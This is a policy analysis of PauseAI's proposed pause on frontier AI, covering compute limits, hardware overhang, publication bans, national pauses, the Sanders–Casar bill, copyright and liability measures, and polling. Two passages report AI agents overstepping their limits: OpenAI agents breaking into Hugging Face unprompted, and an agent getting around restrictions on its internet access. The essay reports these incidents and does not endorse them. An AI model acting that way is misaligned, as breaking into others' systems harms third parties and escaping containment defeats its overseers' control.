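All of this assumes that dangerous training needs many chips. PauseAI expects some development to go underground if the world bans it, but thinks that criminals and other private groups are unlikely to secretly train an artificial general intelligence "for at least a decade" after large technology companies could do so. It also points out that a ban would remove the business incentive. This is a good argument, because few investors would fund a model they could never sell.

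PauseAI's figure of a decade is more doubtful. If the first such system takes 100,000 H100s and a secret group can afford 100, the cost has to fall a thousandfold before the group can build one. That would take five years if better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, as Epoch estimates, and chips kept getting cheaper at the rate they did until 2021. It would take ten years if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year. So PauseAI is right if a pause slows algorithmic progress to a little over a third of its recent pace. That could happen, since the companies that do most of this research would have much less reason to pay for it.

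PauseAI proposes two long-term measures for this problem. Its February 2025 proposal says governments "should consider" limiting hardware advances by restricting lithography, chip design and new kinds of computing such as photonic chips, which calculate with light. It also suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of runtime improvements, which get more out of a finished model.

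If a model costs $500,000 to train today, better chips alone would cut that to $5,000 in about 17 years, while better algorithms alone would do it in a little over four. Limiting the publication of algorithms would therefore matter much more than limiting chips, but it would be much harder to enforce.

A hardware limit is at least practical, because so few companies make chipmaking machines. But the same factories make chips for phones, cars and medical scanners, so freezing progress in AI chips alone would be hard. Everyone would lose some benefits of better chips, including lower electricity use, since newer chips usually do more calculations with the same power. PauseAI is concerned about consumer hardware, so a narrower rule could let chips get more efficient while capping how much computing one device can do or how fast it connects to others.

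### Secret algorithms

PauseAI's usual example of a dangerous publication is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight chips. To block the paper, a censor would have had to recognize the design's potential, which became obvious to most people only when ChatGPT appeared five years later. Blocking it might also have greatly delayed AlphaFold 2, which relies on a related design.

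PauseAI's other example in *Building the Pause Button* is weaker. The language model ALBERT has up to 18 times fewer parameters than the earlier BERT because it reuses the same parameters in every layer. This saves much more memory than computation, so ALBERT is poor evidence of how quickly the computation needed for training falls.

PauseAI's older precedent for such a ban is illegal pornography. *Building the Pause Button* specifies child pornography, which is illegal to make, distribute or possess. The comparison is correct on one point, since most countries ban some information and few people object.

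Algorithms otherwise have little in common with illegal images. Police can recognise an illegal image on sight, and software can match copies against a database of known ones. An efficient algorithm may be a few lines of mathematics, which anyone who remembers it can write down again in different words. Illegal images have no legitimate use, whereas an efficient algorithm might also train a system that finds tumours. Laws against the images are worthwhile even though many copies still circulate, because every copy they remove prevents some harm. Controls on an algorithm could fail after one leak to a determined laboratory.

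Biosecurity, the newer precedent, is much more like AI research, but its record doesn't really support PauseAI's claim that limits on publication have worked "quite effectively" there.

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The NSABB, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. The board changed its mind after the researchers revised their papers, and the journals published both in 2012. Engel-Glatter's *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu* reviews the debate and notes doubts about whether restricting publication was suitable or effective.

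The board couldn't have forced the journals to comply. FAS's *Dual Use Research* explains that the board's decisions have no legal authority, although researchers who ignored them could lose government funding. The British geneticist Paul Nurse told Scientific American (*Paul Nurse*) that it was "almost impossible" to control such publications, partly because the restrictions stop at national borders. A decade after the bird flu dispute, Poste and Gillum (2023) found that the rules for publishing research that could be misused were still unclear.

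Other examples support PauseAI better. In 2013 Californian researchers described what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin but held back its genetic sequence because they knew of no treatment. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940 and kept a great deal from Germany. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge him to build a bomb.

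These scientists agreed to keep quiet, whereas PauseAI proposes a ban. In the United States, a ban would have to overcome the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A judge would probably be even less sympathetic to a ban on publishing a method for training chatbots.

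The controls would also harm science. FAS warns of a "chilling effect", since researchers may avoid subjects they expect to have trouble publishing on. In AI, the loss would include some safety research. Alignment researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more honest and less harmful. It also made chatbots far more useful, so officials could easily have counted it as a dangerous algorithm.

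A ban on publishing would also mainly affect universities, because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret and could keep using methods they weren't allowed to publish. In MIRI's treaty, Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, prohibiting work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better ways to train a model across scattered computers. This would burden scientists more than PauseAI's limit, but it makes more sense as a way to stop progress.

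### Hardware overhang

Chips would keep improving during a pause unless governments prevented it, which is the basis of one of the best-known objections to pausing. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that computing power could build up during a pause and then be used all at once when it ended, an effect called hardware overhang. PauseAI quotes her argument on its objections page.

Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 3 times as much after four years, 16 times as much after ten and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause in one step, developers could immediately train much larger models for the same money. AI abilities might jump too quickly for anyone to notice and fix problems.

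These numbers are less alarming next to normal growth. Epoch found that the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the sudden 16-fold jump that hardware would cause after a ten-year pause equals about two years of growth at that rate. The jump would be dangerous if nobody were ready for it, but ten years of safety research should help.

Better algorithms could add far more than better chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for ten years, developers could train the same model with 59,000 times less compute. At 1.5-fold a year, they would need 58 times less, and chips and algorithms together would give about a 900-fold gain. Belrose's passage is about hardware, but PauseAI's limits on algorithms may matter more than its limits on hardware for preventing a jump.

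PauseAI calls overhang "a serious concern". It supports pausing "relevant compute improvements" too, and says nobody should end the pause until they know how to build safe AI, including with the better hardware. It also refers to strong arguments that overhang is unlikely, including one from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. AI Impacts asked whether other technologies had shown an overhang after progress stopped, and answered "No".

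Record building heights, for example, did not jump back to their earlier trend after the Depression and the Second World War held back construction. The Empire State Building held the record from 1931 until 1970. Engineering improved a lot in those four decades, yet the next record holder, the World Trade Center, was only about 9% taller.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post expects that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. Progress in AI, the commenter replied, may instead depend mainly on compute, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. This is a good point, because chip companies would still be selling to people who run existing models, play games or forecast the weather.

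AI has probably been through an overhang already. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards. Such cards had been improving for over a decade without much attention from AI researchers. Around that time, the compute used in leading training runs began doubling about every six months instead of about every 20. But the increase took years, partly because companies had to build large clusters of chips. After a pause, the jump could be much faster because companies would already have the clusters, having kept them to run older models.

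When the pause ends, an agency could raise the compute limit threefold each year and require safety results at every step, so that the stored-up hardware came into use gradually. PauseAI's proposal doesn't include such a schedule, but its agency could adopt one without changing the rest of the plan. A schedule wouldn't help if the treaty collapsed. Countries would then have ten years of better chips, no agreed limit on using them and a strong incentive to start training at once.

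## What PauseAI asks of national governments, and the support it claims

In both dated versions of its proposal, PauseAI writes that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, especially the United States or California. But in its theory of change, PauseAI tells supporters not to expect a local pause, because companies and countries are racing each other. On its objections page, it lists a national pause among the compromises that might be worse than no pause, since "potentially worse actors" could then be the first to build human-level AI.

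The first two statements are compatible, because a government can have a duty that nobody expects it to fulfil. The warning is harder to reconcile with them. If an American pause might leave everyone worse off, PauseAI needs to say why the United States should start one today. The proposal adds only that countries can't be expected to pause "for a long time" while others carry on.

### Demand, stopgap or signal

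PauseAI's campaigners have rarely backed their demand for a national pause with a proposed law. PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024) was a plan to send parcels to about 600 American politicians, including the president and every member of Congress. Each would get two books about AI risk, a booklet of legislative ideas and a T-shirt, but no draft legislation. The organisers didn't expect the kits to lead directly to new laws, and they admitted that no government had yet acted in line with PauseAI's proposal.

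The national pause makes more sense as a stopgap. In 2023 PauseAI suggested that Britain and the United States could pause until other countries joined them, and the words "for a long time" don't rule out a short pause. How long it could last depends on the country's lead. If American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and stop, the Chinese companies will catch up in eight months at their current speed. They would probably slow down, though, because they learn a lot from American research and from the outputs of American models. At half their current speed, they would need 16 months.

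If the United States paused first, it would give away the main thing it could offer in return for a Chinese pause. But countries that are behind tend to reject limits that would keep them there. The Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb, and agreed to limit its missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. A short American pause might therefore make a treaty more acceptable to China, though few American politicians would want to give up some of their country's lead.

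A stopgap also needs a way to end if no treaty follows, and PauseAI doesn't provide one. A country that adopted the proposal alone and followed it exactly would have to keep waiting for safe AI while its rivals overtook it.

A national pause could show other governments that a country is serious, because the country would be giving something up. Such signals can work, but a country may have to try more than once. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union started again in February 1987. Moscow announced another halt in 1991, Congress imposed one on American tests in 1992, and these moratoriums helped prepare the way for the test ban treaty of 1996.

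PauseAI's sentence about individual countries probably works best as a signal of this kind, or as a moral claim that no government should run such a risk. In its FAQ, PauseAI says it is "primarily" asking for an international pause, and da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is "no long-term answer".

Keeping the sentence hurts PauseAI politically. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of PauseAI US's conference in Washington, describes a talk by Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner on AI risk. A congressional staffer had once asked him whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb and that the countries should negotiate, as they did in the Cold War. The staffer seemed to accept this, but one who knew PauseAI's proposal could have quoted it back at him.

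A pause would be even harder for California. Many of the leading companies have their headquarters there but do much of their training elsewhere, including in Texas and Tennessee. A state law would have to bind companies wherever their chips were, and they could respond by moving their offices. In December 2025 Donald Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

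### The Sanders bills

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most direct attempt at an American pause. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar propose a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced AI development". It would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

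Sanders and Casar would end the temporary pause much sooner than PauseAI would. Training could resume once the agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models, even if nobody had solved alignment. But their ban on superintelligence is stricter because it is permanent, whereas PauseAI would accept a superintelligence that was safe and under democratic control. They also define superintelligence broadly, to include any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would argue that the best models of 2026 already meet this definition.

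Sanders and Casar also promise to make international agreements official American policy, according to the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But the American pause wouldn't wait for those agreements, so PauseAI's warning about worse actors fully applies to it.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban. A short pause would sacrifice fewer of these benefits, since people could presumably keep using existing models. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Forkast reported that it had no cosponsors before the November midterm elections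 and described it as more of a marker than a near-term threat to the industry.

Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Gizmodo reports that it would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions, including government approval of AI systems before release and protection against higher electricity prices. The moratorium would limit the growth of computing power but wouldn't restrict training, so companies could still start large training runs on the chips they already had.

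### A ban on training with copyrighted material

PauseAI also lists two ways a country could slow AI without a treaty. One is to ban training AI systems on copyrighted material. PauseAI argues that this would help with copyright disputes, slow the growth of inequality and delay superintelligence.

The ban on using copyrighted material would slow training by removing most of the data. In nearly every country, copyright protects a text as soon as it is written, so it covers most of the web as well as books and newspapers. Read literally, PauseAI's wording would exclude even Wikipedia and most open-source software, because their authors keep the copyright while letting others use the work.

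If the ban exempted freely licensed work, developers could still train on that. In 2025 researchers collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, called the Common Pile, and used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters each. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, released two years earlier. The ban would set back frontier models more, because they need far more text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with at most 2 trillion for the Common Pile models.

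Developers could replace some of the lost training data with problems that have checkable answers or text written by other models, both of which they increasingly use. A new model could learn from the output of an older one trained on millions of copyrighted books, and PauseAI's wording leaves unclear whether this would be illegal. The ban would therefore probably have slowed AI more in 2023 than it would now.

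It would also affect narrow systems that PauseAI wants to leave alone, such as a program that recognises skin diseases from photographs, because those photographs have owners too.

No major country has gone this far. A 2019 EU directive lets companies analyse texts and images they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations and publish a summary of their training data. Japan allows most training on copyrighted works.

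American law depends on "fair use", an exception that judges apply case by case. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Another judge ruled in Meta's favour the same week as the Anthropic ruling, although he thought training without permission would often be illegal. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

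The settlement didn't require Anthropic to destroy its models, so copyright law made training more expensive without stopping it. The largest developers can afford payments like this and small ones can't, so a legal regime based on payment could strengthen the companies PauseAI most wants to restrain.

### Liability for crimes

The other measure is to make developers liable for "criminal acts committed using their AI systems". This could mean that developers must compensate victims or that prosecutors can charge developers with the crime. Compensation is the more workable reading, because criminal law usually requires the accused to have known about the crime or at least been reckless, and a developer rarely knows what one of its millions of users is doing.

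Liability would slow AI by making risky models more expensive to release. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a new model and sees a 1% chance that criminals will use it to do $30 billion of damage. If the victims bear the loss, the company has little reason to hesitate. If the company has to pay, its expected cost is $300 million. It would still release the model, but it would spend $100 million on safeguards that halved the risk. If the chance were 5%, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion, and the company would not release the model.

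Liability works much less well for the disasters PauseAI fears most, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A company worth $50 billion would lose the same amount whether it caused $50 billion or $5 trillion in damage, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue it.

PauseAI's wording also has a gap, which became obvious in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal telling them to. It would be hard to call this a criminal act committed "using" an AI system.

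American law usually doesn't hold manufacturers liable for crimes that other people commit with their products. A carmaker isn't liable when bank robbers escape in one of its cars, and a 2005 federal law shields gun makers from most lawsuits over shootings. California has moved slightly in PauseAI's direction. Since January 2026, AI developers sued there can no longer argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own.

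Europe has gone further. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It imposes strict liability, which means victims have to show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as money lost to a fraudster using a chatbot.

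### What the branches ask for

PauseAI expects its national groups to adapt the common strategy to local conditions, as PauseAI's *National Groups* explains. In practice, the groups mostly ask their governments for measures well short of a national pause.

PauseAI US supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would not have paused training, since a careful developer could have trained models of any size. Its threshold was also ten times higher than PauseAI's, and it did not impose strict liability, under which even a careful developer would have to pay for damage.

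The industry still fought the bill, with Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). They argued that it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them, and that this would hurt innovation. OpenAI added that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. These objections would apply far more strongly to a pause on training.

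Liability also has critics, although the companies' distinction between development and use might seem to favour PauseAI's liability measure, which applies only after someone has misused a model. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* reports that academics, engineers and company founders, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, criticised SB 1047's approach to liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost, even when people used them for low-risk purposes. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Kleinman (2025), the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, called this "a landmark moment", but the law does not limit what developers can train once they have published their frameworks.

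In 2026 PauseAI US organised meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 volunteers. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, the volunteers asked members of Congress to support a global treaty halting frontier AI and to say publicly that AI could cause human extinction. As a compromise, members could support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which federal officials would test advanced models before release. The requests it lists did not include a national pause.

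PauseAI UK has worked mainly on putting AI on Parliament's agenda. Sixty-three politicians signed its 2025 open letter to Google DeepMind, and several of the MPs who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Next, it wanted the AI Security Institute to be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, and it began a campaign for an AI liability law, which it considered the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term.

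The demands at the group's street protests are closer to the proposal. In February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, organised a march in London that called on chief executives to back a pause. Hundreds marched again in November, and the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that they wanted a pause in advanced AI development and tighter regulation. One protester called for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems, and another called for international regulation.

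PauseAI UK had estimated that attendance at its protests doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 730 by November. A report of "hundreds" is consistent with that growth, but also with none.

Smaller countries can do little by pausing because they don't train frontier models. David Gould of PauseAI Australia argues that they can instead press the United States and China to agree to a treaty. He writes that Australia gets on fairly well with the Americans and trades heavily with China. He initially put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%. He has since raised his estimate but still thinks the chance is nowhere near 50%.

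### Where the 64% and the 69% come from

Since at least October 2024, PauseAI has said in its proposal that 64% to 69% of the American public supports a pause. The higher figure probably comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that surveyed 1,099 American adults in mid-2023 and found that 69.1% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. PauseAI included this result in its October 2024 list, *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, YouGov had also found 69% support for such a pause among 20,810 adults.

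Both polls asked about the letter's six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. PauseAI proposes a much stricter pause, with no fixed length, on every model above a certain size. YouGov also began its question by telling respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which probably made respondents more likely to agree.

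Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in spring 2023 using more neutral wording. It estimated that 51% would support a pause on AI research, 25% would oppose it and 20% were neutral. It noted that YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with other wordings. Support for a pause in 2023 ranged from about half to more than two-thirds, depending on the wording.

The origin of the 64% figure is unclear. No poll in PauseAI's 2024 list gives that figure for a pause. A Future of Life Institute survey also found 64%, but the institute ran it in autumn 2025, when PauseAI had already been using the number for at least a year. PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems* reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should develop AI at or beyond human level until it can be proven safe and controllable. The match is a coincidence,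 but it helps PauseAI because the view in the survey is much closer to its actual demand than a six-month pause is.

PauseAI's list also includes a poll result that the proposal doesn't quote. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked Americans about an international treaty to ban any "smarter-than-human" AI. About 49% were in favour and 20% against. This question comes closest to PauseAI's main demand, and the treaty got less support than a pause did in any of the other polls.

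Two later polls found support in or near the range PauseAI claims. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults in summer 2025 favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until "stronger regulations" were in place. In September 2026 Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported it, as did 63% of Republicans, and 25% were opposed. Both pauses would end once governments had made rules, which is an easier condition to meet than the guarantee of safety PauseAI requires.

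Support drops sharply when people can choose a milder policy. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 63% preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and at most about a fifth chose the ban.

| Pollster | Date | American sample | What people were asked about | Support |
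|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% |
| Rethink Priorities | Spring 2023 | 2,444 adults | Pause on AI research, neutral wording | 51% |
| Sentience Institute | Mid-2023 | 1,099 adults | Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause on AI that outperforms humans, until stronger regulations | 67% |
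| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | No AI at or beyond human level until proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on more powerful AI, with mandatory standards as the alternative | At most about 21% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Sanders–Casar bill | 68% |

Few of these polls mention the drawbacks of a pause. Gallup came closer in spring 2025, when it found that 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both. A national pause would make them choose, but an international one might not, which is another reason for PauseAI to put the treaty first.

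People may also not care enough about the issue to vote on it. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed about 28 surveys and found that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue, and that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. In Verasight's poll, 67% favoured the pause, but only 36% strongly favoured it.

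This has probably changed somewhat since 2023. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence, who wants to pause both AI development and data centre construction, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August 2026, partly by appealing to voters' fears about data centres. But voters can fear a nearby data centre without worrying about superintelligence.

PauseAI's leaders seem to understand that polls aren't enough. In its theory of change, PauseAI says that a lack of public support isn't the problem. Da Rui and Fournes borrow sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that movements impress politicians through their numbers, unity, commitment and respectability. A few hundred marchers can show commitment, but they are far fewer than 64% of a country.

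### What companies and the White House did in 2026

Several developers paused some of their work in 2026, for their own reasons. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped more work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

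These pauses were much smaller than the one PauseAI wants. The companies chose when to stop and restart, and they were concerned with keeping agents contained inside their own systems. Competitors carried on, and customers could still use the existing models. A two-week pause also gives rivals little advantage. If their training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they grow by about 6% in that time.

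Still, the pauses show that a leading company can stop a large training run at short notice without collapsing. Sanders and Casar had complained in September that the companies had taken no meaningful steps to honour earlier promises to halt development if they couldn't proceed safely. The complaint was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused for two weeks, but fairer to Anthropic, which had weakened its promise in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

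Company leaders have been willing to support a joint slowdown. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI if other countries did the same. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. But a slowdown falls short of a pause, and neither company promised to wait until safety could be guaranteed.

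The July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called only for tools that could slow AI down. PauseAI also wants governments to build such tools, but wants the pause to start now.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could follow its own rules and pass the audit while training a model of any size, so even full compliance would not bring a pause closer.

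Trump also ruled out anything stronger. He vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". PauseAI needs the American president more than any other politician, because he would negotiate the treaty. Congress could in theory impose a national pause without him, but it would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.
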